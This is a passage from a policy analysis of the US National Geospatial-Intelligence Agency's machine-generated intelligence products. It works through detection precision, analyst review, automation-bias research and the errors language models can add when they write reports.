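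The watermark rule in the ODNI directive is more likely to have survived. The directive is based on the National Security Act and other laws, and the new memorandum directs agency heads to update their policies once the replacement guidance appears, which suggests that existing policies continue until then. But the directive was meant to advance the goals of the rescinded memorandum and relies on the framework for its risk rules, so a lawyer could argue that it is "associated guidance" too. NGA most likely still has to tell readers about AI-made data, with generous exceptions, until ODNI rewrites the directive. Even if it doesn't, the new memorandum doesn't prevent NGA from keeping its label.

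### What AI labels do to readers

Whitworth expected the label to make readers ask questions. Experiments with members of the public give limited support for that expectation and also suggest that a label can mislead.

*People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made, Because They Assume Full AI Automation* (Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2024) describes two online experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants judged headlines less accurate, and were less willing to share them, when the headlines carried an AI label. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline as false. It appeared whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or a machine had written it.

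That kind of distrust would be of little use in an intelligence report. Of the 24 aircraft in the airfield example, 18 are real. A commander who becomes slightly more doubtful about all 24 is no better at telling which six are false alarms. Altay and Gilardi traced the effect to readers' assumption that AI had written the whole item without human supervision. NGA's matrix could keep readers from wrongly assuming this about a report that an analyst wrote and software only sent, if they read more than the large words on the border.

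*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025), found no such distrust. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label saying an expert AI model wrote the message, others saw one crediting a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95 percent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it.

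The length of the material may explain the different results. Readers have little besides the source by which to judge a headline, but a policy message contains arguments that can persuade them regardless of who wrote it. An aircraft count is more like a headline, and a language model's report on the airfield is more like a policy message. If the comparison holds, the label would affect trust least in the products where the machine does the most interpreting. This is speculative, since neither experiment used intelligence reports or professional readers, and both asked people what they believed and would share instead of observing whether they went back to check the source.

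Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) used a task closer to the military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice presented as coming from a person or from AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A commander who has seen a few demonstrations of Maven may well be in the group that tends to rely on AI too much.

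Participants also responded to how competent the researchers said the adviser was. This suggests that a line on NGA's label giving the model's tested precision for that type of object, in similar terrain and weather, would help a commander more than knowing that a machine made the count.

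## Errors when nobody checks each detection

NGA does not appear to have published the tested precision of any model behind its machine-generated products, so any estimate of the effect of skipping analyst review must start from assumed numbers. The arithmetic is the same for any detector, though, and it shows which facts about a real detector would change the estimate.

### A search for launchers

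Suppose NGA searches 100,000 possible parking places for mobile missile launchers, and 1 percent of the places hold a launcher when the satellite passes. The detector has a recall of 90 percent, so it reports 900 of the 1,000 launchers and misses 100. It also reports a launcher at 0.5 percent of the 99,000 empty places, which adds 495 false alarms. Of its 1,395 reports, 900 are correct, a precision of about 65 percent.

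An analyst then checks each report against its image and rejects 80 percent of the false launchers and, by mistake, 5 percent of the real ones. That leaves 855 real launchers and 99 false ones, and precision rises to about 90 percent. If NGA removes the analyst, commanders get 396 more false reports and 45 more real ones, or almost nine additional false reports for every additional real one.

In most landscapes launchers are much rarer than that. If only 0.1 percent of the places hold one, the same detector finds 90 of the 100 launchers but still raises about 500 false alarms, because the number of empty places has barely changed. Precision falls to about 15 percent, and more than half of the reports are wrong even after the analyst's check. Removing the analyst now adds about 400 false reports and keeps four or five real ones that the analyst would have rejected.

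| Places holding a launcher | Analyst's check | Real launchers reported | False launchers reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No | 900 | 495 | 65% |
| 1% | Yes | 855 | 99 | 90% |
| 0.1% | No | 90 | about 500 | 15% |
| 0.1% | Yes | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

For the general case, let *p* be the share of places that hold the object, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate. Then:

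precision = *pr* ÷ (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If a reviewer rejects a share *a* of the false reports and a share *b* of the real ones, the expected number of real reports per place falls from *pr* to *pr*(1 − *b*), and the expected number of false reports falls from (1 − *p*)*f* to (1 − *p*)*f*(1 − *a*). Over *N* places, dropping the reviewer produces *N*(1 − *p*)*fa* more false reports and *Nprb* more real ones.

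Review multiplies the ratio of real reports to false ones by (1 − *b*) ÷ (1 − *a*), which here is 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 4.75, however rare launchers are. But if engineers cut the detector's false-alarm rate from 0.5 percent to 0.1 percent without losing recall, the detector alone would report 900 real launchers and 99 false ones, slightly better than the original detector and the analyst together. So the case for having a person check each item depends on how accurate the detector is, and it may no longer hold if the detector improves enough.

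As in the airfield example, checking the reports does not recover what the detector missed, which here is 100 launchers. If NGA analysts previously searched the whole image, removing them adds more errors than the table shows.

### When speed is worth the extra errors

The example has so far assumed that review takes no time. At a minute per report, one analyst needs 23 hours to review 1,395 reports. A team of twenty needs 70 minutes, and a launcher crew can drive away in less time than that.

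If half of the real launchers have moved before the reviewed reports arrive, review delivers about 428 useful reports of real launchers, compared with 900 without it. Skipping review then adds 472 useful reports and 396 false ones, which is worthwhile if the benefit of a timely report of a real launcher is at least 0.84 times the harm of a false one. If the launchers stay put, the benefit must be at least 8.8 times the harm. In general, skipping review is better when the ratio of benefit to harm exceeds the number of false reports that review would remove divided by the number of real ones it would lose through mistakes and delay.

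Skipping review is also harder to justify when launchers are rare. If launchers are at 0.1 percent of places and half of them leave before an analyst finishes, the benefit of a real report would have to be about 8.5 times the harm of a false one. If all of them leave, it would still have to be more than four times the harm.

The harm from a false detection depends on how the reader uses the report. If the report only prompts another satellite pass, a false launcher wastes one image, and sending every detection immediately may be sensible even at 15 percent precision. If the report puts a launcher on a target list, the error wastes a missile and may kill whoever was in the truck. When reports are used for warning, the harm builds up more slowly. A watch officer who has chased 500 false launchers in a week will be slower to believe the next report, which may be real.

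In *Sensing the Threat*, Shelby Pierson (2026), NGA's former director for analysis, makes the case for speed on a larger scale. She imagines Chinese forces seeing troop movements across a theatre in near-real time while American decision-makers wait for "sequential human review". She is right that such review causes serious delays where the queue is long and the targets move. But she wants machines to do the detecting and analysts to stay responsible for judgement, so she is not proposing to send commanders reports with no analyst involved. She also notes that for analysis it is often enough to know that an object is a tank, whereas for targeting it matters whether it is a T-72 or a T-90.

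The pressure to drop the check will probably grow even if analysts work as they do now. Whitworth said in his 2025 keynote that the time NGA's models take to run had improved by 80 percent in a year. As the models get faster, the analyst's check makes up a larger share of the total delay.

NGA could also send a detection immediately, marked as unreviewed, and follow it with a confirmation or a correction an hour later. This would work well for pointing satellites, but a correction would be too late if a missile had already been fired at the target.

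### What detectors have scored

The best-known public comparison of Maven with people uses figures that Bloomberg published in February 2024 and the Kyiv Independent repeated. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, and Maven about 60 percent. In snow, Maven's figure fell to 30 percent. NGA has had more than two years since then to retrain its models, so these figures are not a reliable guide to what it uses today.

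The figures in the 2024 comparison appear to describe how many real tanks the soldiers and the software each recognised, which is close to recall. A commander would also need to know how often either reported a tank where there was none, which the figures don't show. In the launcher example, a recall of 30 percent with the same false-alarm rate would mean 300 real launchers among 795 reports, a precision of 38 percent. Precision would be lower still if snow also made false alarms more frequent.

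Earlier figures for Maven seem to contradict each other. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a report that the software was about 80 percent accurate in identifying people, vehicles and types of building a week after its first combat trials at the end of 2017. According to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Katrina Manson's book on the project reports that the early detections were wrong more than half the time, and that the special operators who first received the software in Somalia disconnected it as useless.

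Both could be true, because "accuracy" can refer to different measures. In the example where launchers are at 0.1 percent of places, the detector classifies 99.5 percent of places correctly, but 85 percent of its launcher reports are false. A detector that never reported a launcher would be right about 99.9 percent of places. An accuracy figure for a detector therefore needs to state what it is a percentage of.

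Manson's book also describes a live American raid in which an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. A reviewer who saw no more than the screeners did might well have rejected that detection. The 5 percent of real launchers lost in the example are lost through the same kind of error.

NGA's more recent public figures are about speed and use. In his keynote, Whitworth said the best way to judge a year was by "how quickly you're running inference". He gave the number of users and the improvement in delay, and announced that NGA had accredited two models, but gave no error rate. In Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats*, he attributed the faster detections partly to continuous work on the models' accuracy, again without a number. Pierson calls the technology mature and writes of models that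 outperform people working alone. Her former job makes her view worth taking seriously, and it is quite plausible that the models have improved a lot since 2024, but her claim is still an assertion.

In *The Business of Military AI* (2026), Amos Toh and Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, are much more sceptical. They argue that many claims about how well military AI works remain untested, and that the Pentagon has sharply cut its department-wide testing of major weapons systems. NGA tests its own models, so the cuts don't show that Maven's detectors are untested, but they make it less likely that an outside tester will publish a figure for how well the detectors work.

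Academic benchmarks for overhead imagery are a poor substitute. Researchers usually build them from images that contain the objects they care about, since images of empty fields add little to a model's training and cost money to label. If half of the 100,000 places held a launcher, the detector in the example would have a precision of 99.4 percent. Its precision drops to 65 percent and then 15 percent as launchers become rarer. High precision on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision in a search across a whole country. The recall and false-alarm rate would be more useful to a commander, if someone had measured both in similar conditions.

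### New terrain, weather and decoys

Those two rates hold only while the new images resemble the ones used in training. A model learns whatever separates the labelled examples from their background. If most of the launchers in the training images stood on dry ground in summer, the model may have learned to rely partly on a dark outline against pale soil, which is missing in snow. Images from a different satellite can cause similar problems if the viewing angle or sharpness differs. Pierson describes the target-recognition software of the 1980s and 1990s as brittle in the face of weather, lighting and terrain. The drop from 60 to 30 percent in snow suggests that the later deep-learning models still had some of this weakness.

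Analysts also see less in snow, but they know that it is snowing and can write "possible launcher" or ask for a radar image. A detector may give a drift-covered lorry a score of 0.9 as a launcher because it was not trained to lower its scores for such images.

Unlike weather, an adversary can cause detection errors on purpose. An army can change the outline of its launchers to hide them, or put out plywood decoys, see which ones draw fire, and build more of those. Pierson warns that models trained on a fixed set of images therefore risk becoming obsolete quickly, and that government rules hinder the constant retraining needed to prevent this. Classification often keeps developers from seeing the images they need, and approval processes freeze a model at the version that passed.

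Soldiers using GAMBLER in the field avoid part of this, because they train the model on what their own drones are seeing. But training it in hours or days leaves little time for testing. Pierson says models used for targeting have to be validated across sensors, conditions and time, and nobody can find out in two days how a model trained in August will perform in November.

Reviewing every detection also helps analysts notice when the model starts failing. If they normally reject a third of the detections and one morning reject nearly all of them, they know within an hour that something is wrong. Without analysts, the first person to notice may be a commander whose patrols keep finding tractors where the model reported military vehicles. NGA could get much of the same warning by auditing a sample of detections, but it would have to do so every day and in every region.

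### One mistake in many reports

In practice, false alarms have causes that cluster, but the worked example treats its 495 false alarms as random and spread evenly over the map.

Suppose the 100,000 places are divided evenly among ten commands, each with 100 launchers, 90 of which the detector finds. In one command's region, farmers haul grain in a long trailer that looks like a launcher from above. That command gets 405 of the false alarms, and the other nine get ten each. The total is still 495 and the overall precision is still 65 percent, but 90 percent of the reported launchers are real in nine commands and only 18 percent are real in the tenth. If NGA had printed "precision 65 percent" on every report, the figure would have been correct on average but badly misleading for all ten commanders.

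Repeated looks can make this worse. A cautious reader might accept a launcher only if the detector reports it on two satellite passes. If the errors were independent, this rule would work very well. An empty place would have a one in 40,000 chance (0.5 percent of 0.5 percent) of producing a false alarm on both passes, so only two or three of the 99,000 empty places would pass the test. About 810 of the 1,000 real launchers would pass if they all stayed where they were, so precision would be over 99 percent.

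If the false alarms come from parked grain trailers, however, all 495 reappear on the second pass. The rule then keeps every false alarm and drops 90 of the real launchers the detector had found, so precision falls to 62 percent while the reader's confidence rises.

The same thing can happen when a detection enters a larger system. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson counts more than 179 data feeds into the Maven Smart System. If one of them carries a false launcher detection, it appears as a dot on the map, and an officer may mention it in a daily report. Somebody in another headquarters who then sees a launcher at the same coordinates on the map and in the report may conclude that two sources agree, when both come from the same false detection. NGA's label might prevent this if it stayed attached, but a border around a product is lost when somebody copies out only the coordinates.

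Whitworth has described corroboration as the safeguard, telling Defense One that distinguishing combatants from non-combatants takes "layers" and that in this business "you're always looking for some corroboration". This safeguard is sound if the second layer could have disagreed with the first. A radar image read by a different model or by a person could have, but another ordinary photograph read by the same model mostly couldn't. Pierson reports that there is no clear doctrine for how a machine's confidence and errors carry through into analytic products, so each headquarters has to work out for itself which of its layers are independent. Toh and Ayoub fear that such errors could cascade until a system both misidentifies civilians as targets and overlooks real threats.

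People repeat mistakes too. Analysts who took the same course and read each other's reports will tend to misjudge the same trailer. The machine's error is easier to correct, because engineers who find it can fix it in every region at once and search the records for every report it affected, whereas several hundred analysts would have to be retrained. But analysts have different backgrounds, and in a large enough group someone is likely to know farm equipment well enough to recognize the trailer.

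### How many false reports a reviewer catches

All the calculations about review assume that the analyst rejects 80 percent of the false launchers. No public experiment seems to have had trained imagery analysts check a detector's output on real satellite images, so the evidence comes from similar tasks.

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* describes the closest set-up, a series of five experiments at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Participants had to decide whether images full of L shapes also contained a T. In four of the experiments, the images had boxes drawn on them like those of an object detector, with some deliberate errors. Participants consistently found it harder to notice a T that had no box than a box around something that wasn't a T. They did better overall when the boxes were more accurate, but in many cases they also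 overlooked more of the remaining errors. Warning them to watch for a particular kind of error made very little difference.

Radiologists show the same imbalance, even though they are experts in the images they read. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the software wrongly gave no prompt, the share of cancers that the median reader found fell from 71 to 39 percent. Readers also spent less time looking at those cases. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), apparently writing about the same study, adds that the radiologists coped well with false prompts. These results suggest that an NGA reviewer can catch a good share of the false launchers but, with the detector's boxes on the screen, won't find many of the 100 missed ones, even with the whole image open.

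How well reviewers catch errors also depends on which errors remain. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested this with face recognition in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*. They took pairs of photographs of different people that one of four commercial algorithms had scored as similar, and sorted them by the strictest setting each pair would have passed. The loosest setting lets through about one false match in a thousand comparisons and the strictest about one in a million. Each of 801 untrained volunteers then judged twelve pairs, nine of them false matches, without being told the algorithm's decision. They caught some of the false matches, but a smaller share of those that would have passed the stricter settings, and the share they caught varied by algorithm.

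People have brain regions specialised for faces and none for missile trucks, but the reason for the decline probably applies to launchers too. A strict setting removes the obvious errors and leaves the ones that look like the target. In the launcher example, suppose that NGA improves the detector until its false-alarm rate is 0.1 percent, and that the analyst catches only half of the harder errors that remain. With launchers at 1 percent of places, review now removes about 50 false launchers and 45 real ones, which is barely worth an analyst's time, let alone the delay. With launchers at 0.1 percent, it still removes about 50 false ones but only four or five real ones. Checking each item can therefore become pointless for common objects while remaining valuable for rare ones, and NGA could reasonably treat railcars and launchers differently.

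The tasks most like military identification instead test whether people follow bad advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after seeing the advice. People with a little knowledge of AI switched after its advice about 25 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Switching wasn't always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. It is also understandable, because participants identified an average of only 2.65 of five practice aircraft correctly, little better than guessing.

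Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point, comparing them with 702 university-educated people of about the same age from the earlier public sample. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the answer by looking closely at the picture, the AI's advice was sometimes wrong. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimate that the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was said to be.

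A catch rate of 92 percent for a military reviewer, inferred from the 8 percent, would be too generous. The 8 percent excludes cadets whose own first answer was already wrong, because they had nothing to switch. The cadets also judged each aircraft before seeing any advice, whereas someone reviewing detections sees the box first. And the design couldn't test what happens when the software marks nothing, which is where the radiologists did worst. The result still suggests that training, or the kind of person who goes to West Point, makes a difference.

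The opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, was more common. Kahn and colleagues counted participants as making it in about 45 percent of the trials in both groups, although they note that some people may simply have been confident in their first answer. They also cite the 1988 shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655. By their account, the USS *Vincennes*'s combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected the identification. The 5 percent figure for launchers that a reviewer wrongly rejects may be optimistic, and in some uses accepting the rejected report would have prevented a killing.

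Pairing people with software may bring no benefit on average. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that giving professional radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. They also point out that people still add something when they know things the software doesn't. An analyst who has watched one airfield for ten years has that kind of knowledge, but a reviewer who sees only a cropped box and a score can't contribute it.

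All of these experiments call for some caution. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine sources that found people relying too much on AI and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the outcome. The evidence for over-reliance was much weaker or absent where the participants were experts doing something like their real job. NGA's analysts are experts with a great deal at stake, which suggests they would do better than the volunteers, though the mammography result leaves room for doubt.

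### The reply that the check was already a formality

Defenders of NGA's policy could argue, with some good evidence, that all this describes a careful reviewer, and that real reviewers under time pressure mostly click "yes". Manson interviewed an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the Maven Smart System at first but ended up pressing "accept, accept, accept" as candidates appeared on his screen. According to GZERO Media, he could see little of why the software had picked them. The system's capacity has risen from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 since it acquired language models. Checking 5,000 targets a day for one minute each would take 83 hours of work daily.

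Army leaders want to go faster still. Whitworth said in his keynote that their goal was for a unit to choose or dismiss a thousand targets in an hour. He also praised a 20-person targeting cell that had matched the work of more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. If a cell of that size took on the Army's goal, each person would have at most 72 seconds per decision.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that over-reliance on automation erodes a person's ability to meaningfully control the system. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 that killed three people after the US Patriot air-defence system's automated identification went wrong. They attribute the accidents partly to the established habit of leaving the system in its automatic settings. Experience does not reliably prevent over-reliance. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites research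 in which experienced pilots were more likely than novices to miss a problem that the automation hadn't flagged.

Review done as a formality is also nearly worthless in the launcher example. A reviewer who rejects 10 percent of the false launchers and 1 percent of the real ones raises precision from 65 to 67 percent, and the reports still wait in the queue. The review may even do harm if a commander sees that an analyst approved the report and becomes less cautious. An immediate report labeled "machine-generated" is better than one delayed for such a review.

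But bad review can be fixed without ending review. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI seemed confident. Letting the software decide the cases it was confident about, and giving people the uncertain ones along with its prediction, worked best in the experiment. At NGA, this would be a form of exception review, with analysts spending 72 seconds per report on fewer reports, or several minutes per report on fewer still. But the fact-checking software did not face adversaries using decoys, and a target list would still need a person to look at the confident cases.

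The evidence of reflexive clicking is also of limited use to NGA because the man pressing "accept" was an artillery targeter receiving detections, not an imagery analyst at the agency that produces them. When NGA sends out a detection that none of its analysts has looked at, a recipient like him is the person left to check it.

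## Errors added when a language model writes the report

An officer who receives only a detection can compare the marked box with the image. If software has turned the detection into a written report, the officer also has to judge the text. A fixed template and a language model both pass on the detector's errors, but the language model can add errors of its own.

### One report written two ways

Suppose NGA photographs a foreign missile base, Site X, once a week. In today's image, the detector finds three transporters, the trucks that carry missiles, with confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. It found one in last week's image, but cloud hid the northern half of the base, and the image file includes a note about it. Engineers have checked the scores against real outcomes and found them accurate, so a detection with a score of 0.6 is right 60 percent of the time.

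A template would produce something like "Site X: 3 transporters. Previous week: 1. Change: +2." A language model with the same detections and a file of old reports on the base might write "Three missile transporters are very likely present at Site X, up from one last week, in preparation for an exercise."

Both reports start from a count of three that is probably wrong. Each detection is more likely right than wrong, but if their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 43 percent. The chance that at least two are right is 88 percent. A programmer could make the template print "at least 2", but a plain count does not show the scores behind it.

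The comparison is even weaker, because last week's cloud could account for the whole increase. Counts can also change on clear days when nothing has moved. Suppose three transporters stay parked for two weeks, and the detector has a recall of 90 percent and raises no false alarms. It finds all three in 73 percent of images and two in 24 percent, so the two weekly counts will differ 41 percent of the time. A programmer can stop the template from comparing images that cover different ground. Instructing a language model not to make such comparisons is less dependable, because the model generates text that is probable given its instructions rather than executing them as fixed rules. It may also take the earlier count from the wrong week's report.

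The language model added the claim about an exercise. Many old reports on Site X mention exercises, so the claim fits the pattern, but the trucks may have come in for repairs. An officer who opens the image will see trucks and may then accept the explanation, though no single photograph could confirm it. Why the trucks came is the kind of question that Bredenkamp reserved for people in her May 2026 speech. Breaking Defense quoted her as saying that the ability to ask "What does this actually mean?" is "irreplaceable human expertise".

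The model also left out the note about cloud, perhaps because it was writing a short sentence. "Very likely" fits the best detection but not the claim in the sentence. In ODNI's analytic standards, 43 percent falls in the band for "unlikely", which runs from 20 to 45 percent. A sentence that followed the standards would say that at least two transporters are very likely present and that cloud prevents a comparison with last week.

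| Possible error | Template | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong count | Repeats the detector's count | Repeats it, or miscounts a long list |
| Wrong comparison | Subtracts two counts that may not be comparable | Does the same, or uses the wrong earlier report |
| Invented cause | Cannot happen unless somebody wrote a cause into the template | Can add one that suits the older reports |
| Lost caveat | Happens if the template has no field for it | Can happen in any report, even when the caveat is in the input |
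| Wrong confidence word | Follows a table, which may be wrong | May copy the word that usually appears in such reports |

Engineers could combine the two methods. A program would calculate the counts, changes and confidence words, the language model would write the sentences around them, and a second program would reject any draft with a number that is not in the data. This would remove most of the numerical errors but would do much less about errors in causes and caveats, which can't be checked by matching numbers.

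Longer reports are also more likely to contain errors. If 2 percent of the model's sentences contain something its input doesn't support, a ten-sentence report has an 18 percent chance of at least one such error. At 1,000 reports a day, about 180 would contain one, in addition to any errors made by the detector. The 2 percent is an assumption, because NGA does not appear to have published an error rate for text written by a language model.

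Checking prose also takes longer than checking detections, because ten sentences may send a reviewer to several images and old reports.

### When the model reads the image itself

In the example, a separate detector found the trucks. A vision-language model, which takes an image and produces text about it, could in principle both find the trucks and write the report, but it would have trouble with the size of satellite images. An image covering ten kilometres by ten at half a metre per pixel is 20,000 pixels on each side. If a model accepts images of 1,000 pixels a side and the software shrinks the picture to fit, each pixel covers ten metres and a 12-metre transporter is only about one pixel long.

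The alternative is to cut the image into 400 tiles and run the model on each. Every tile is then sharp enough, but a truck on the boundary between two tiles can be counted twice or missed, and something still has to add up the counts. The model also has to work out where each tile is on the map. Models that accept larger images need fewer tiles.

In late 2024, Mark Munsell, NGA's first chief AI officer, said in DefenseScoop's *‘One-two punch’* that large models did not yet handle boundaries and particular geographic locations well, because they had learned about places mainly from words in gazetteers, encyclopedias and atlases. A model with this weakness could put the base on the wrong side of a border in a report on Site X. Models have improved a great deal since then, so his remark is a poor guide to what they do today, but NGA has not published a score for how well they now handle locations.

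Detectors trained on many labelled examples of one type of object generally still find it better than multimodal models do. Multimodal models tend to do better when there are few or no labelled examples, as with a new type of launcher. It therefore makes sense to use a detector to count familiar objects and a multimodal model to suggest what an unfamiliar one might be. Suggestions about unfamiliar objects are also the ones that most need an analyst's review.

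Public benchmarks are as poor a guide to language models here as they are to detectors. Choosing which of five words describes a picture doesn't test whether a model will report an aircraft on an empty apron. A useful test would score each sentence separately for the count, the location and the explanation.

### Language models in NGA's own production

NGA has an unusual resource for building a report-writing model. Breaking Defense (2024) reported in August that Munsell had described experiments to combine the agency's images with "millions and millions" of human reports about what they show. A model trained on such pairs could learn both what a transporter looks like from above and how analysts write about one.

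In the DefenseScoop interview, Munsell said that early in 2025 NGA would have a language model that could answer questions about "every NGA report ever written". He compared its knowledge to that of analysts who had worked on one subject for 30 years. He called the method retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches a library for passages related to a question, and the language model then writes an answer using those passages.

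Munsell also said that the model was "being trained" on the reports, which normally means something different from retrieval. Training changes the model's internal numbers, and afterwards nobody can say which report a sentence came from, whereas retrieval keeps the passages separate so that the answer can cite them. When Whitworth spoke in May 2025 of training industry models on NGA's reports, either the agency had added training to retrieval or he was using the word loosely. The difference matters when no analyst reviews the report, because readers can trace the sources of retrieved text much more easily.

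Training on NGA's reports could also teach a model to sound more reliable than it is. Analysts wrote "very likely" after studying an image, and usually after a colleague had checked their draft. The model learns when analysts used the phrase, but not how often its own statements are right.

In June 2025, a few days after Whitworth's remarks about products made without human hands, NGA was preparing to give generative AI to trained staff, including analysts in all its mission areas. CDO Magazine's *US Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to Deploy GenAI to Enhance Capabilities* covered the plan on 10 June. NGA called human oversight "essential" and said the technology "enhances rather than replaces human expertise". An analyst who drafts a paragraph with a chatbot can still delete an exercise that the chatbot invented.

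The agency was still developing its language models a year later, in May 2026. Its new Rapid Capabilities Office buys and tests commercial technology quickly. The office's first prototypes would include large language models to "automate time-sensitive analytic tasks", according to ISS Tracker's *National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to open programs to more vendors*. ISS Tracker also reported that Markham said that month that NGA had "neither the time nor the expertise" to build the most advanced models from scratch. NGA therefore depends on models that companies trained mostly for other purposes.

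In the clearest public example of automated reporting at NGA, an analyst writes a report once, and a system fills in every other format and sends it through every channel. Gina Hurtado, who manages NGA's ASPEN programme, described the system, which NGA had recently deployed, at a July 2026 event held by the United States Geospatial Intelligence Foundation (USGIF), according to USGIF's *Mission Focus*. An analyst has looked at the image, but a caveat could still get lost between a two-page report and a one-line alert. It is unclear from the account whether the system uses a language model.

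The public record mostly shows NGA giving language models to analysts and testing prototypes, which makes it somewhat less likely that unreviewed, model-written reports were already routine by the summer of 2026.

### Language models in the Maven Smart System

Public information is better about the language models in the Maven Smart System, though what they write for officers is not an NGA product.

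According to CSIS, Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform connects the command software to language models, and up to spring 2026 the model was Anthropic's Claude. Users can ask for analyses of documents they upload, build assistants that draw on their organisation's data, and create functions without writing code. In a Palantir example from March 2026, the system took in detections from an outside AI system and let users ask an assistant about them in ordinary language.

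Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Katrina Manson that language models could absorb thousands of detections, identify patterns over time and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. Interpreting intent leaves a model more room for invention, such as reporting a military exercise that isn't happening, than counting trucks does. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but neither figure measures how accurate the text was.

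Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, published during the 2026 war with Iran, describes a more modest role. It calls Claude an add-on, a sophisticated interface to the other parts of the system that does not itself recommend targets. Both accounts can be true if officers use the chatbot for different jobs. But even an interface can leave out a caveat when it turns a set of detections into an answer.

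The model may also change, and error rates measured for the old model would not apply to its replacement. CSIS reports that in 2026, after a contract dispute, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Palantir says its software works with many models, so replacing one may be technically manageable.

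### Whether confidence words match the evidence

A system's confidence statements are calibrated if they are right as often as they imply. To test this, staff would collect many statements that a model had called "very likely", find what share were true, and compare it with the 80 to 95 percent that the phrase means in US intelligence.

Suppose NGA checks 200 statements that a language model called "very likely" and finds that 140 of them, or 70 percent, were true. The model should have written "likely" for the group as a whole, but NGA would need separate results for each kind of statement before having software change the wording. If 95 of 100 counts were true but only 45 of 100 explanations were, replacing every "very likely" with "likely" would make the counts sound too doubtful and leave the explanations sounding too certain.

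Current tools may not provide enough information for even this simple test. In July 2026, a year after Whitworth announced NGA's label, panellists at the USGIF event said that AI tools, unlike traditional intelligence products, generally don't communicate confidence, uncertainty or the reliability of their sources. They suggested a framework like the directives that govern analysts' sourcing, under which AI products would come with confidence estimates, explanations, the origin of their sources and a history of validation.

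### The case for model-written reports

Chris Parrett, who leads the Rapid Capabilities Office, complained at the same event that imagery analysts spend much of their time making slides. He wants an analyst to submit one request and have AI find the data, help with the analysis and produce reports in several formats. The analyst would stay responsible for the judgement. Faster reports in a consistent format would help a commander who now gets one command's count in a slide and another's in a paragraph.

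Templates can provide most of that. For a routine count, a template is the better choice because a program can fill it in as fast as the data arrives and the layout never varies. A language model may describe the same three trucks differently on two days and lead a reader to think something has changed.

A language model is more useful when there is too much for anyone to read. If NGA watches 500 bases, a template produces 500 short reports a day, and a model could write one page on the six bases that look unusual. Without that page, people might read nothing about most of the bases. But the model has to judge which six to include, and a reader can't tell from the page whether it left out a seventh. Amanda Fetch, who co-chairs USGIF's working group on machine learning, said that success would mean summaries that reliably surface the right information without missing subtle signs to the contrary.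 She wants people to stay involved until summaries do this consistently.

Each sentence could also link to the image behind it. Clicking on "three transporters" would open today's image with the three boxes drawn on it. Clicking on the comparison with last week would open that week's image, where the reader would see the cloud. A phrase about an exercise would have no image to link to, and software could hold back any sentence without a source.

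However, a working link doesn't show that the sentence is true. A program can easily confirm that the linked report exists, but deciding whether it supports the sentence requires reading both. The model might, for instance, link its claim about an exercise to a genuine report on last year's exercise, and software that only looked for a link would miss the error. A second language model could do a first check, but it may make the same mistakes as the first model.

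The source can also be out of date. Defense One reports that a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killed 175 people. According to the Pentagon's preliminary investigation, the building had once been part of the military base next door but was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Defense One does not attribute that mistake to a language model, but a model that retrieved the old description could have written a clear sentence that linked correctly to its source and was still wrong. Requiring a recent image as well as an old report would give the reader a chance to notice the fence.

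NGA's plans could make such errors harder to trace. MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency* reports that NGA's forthcoming AI blueprint, as Baker described it in June 2026, treats everything the agency does as data, and that analysts' observations go back into its AI systems to improve later work. Reusing analysts' observations is sensible, but if unreviewed machine reports went into the same library, a later report could cite an exercise that a model had invented, and the link would lead to a real NGA report. NGA could prevent this by keeping machine-written text out of the library or by making every link lead back to an image.

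No public test shows how well any such links work in NGA's reports, and they would help only readers who can open them.

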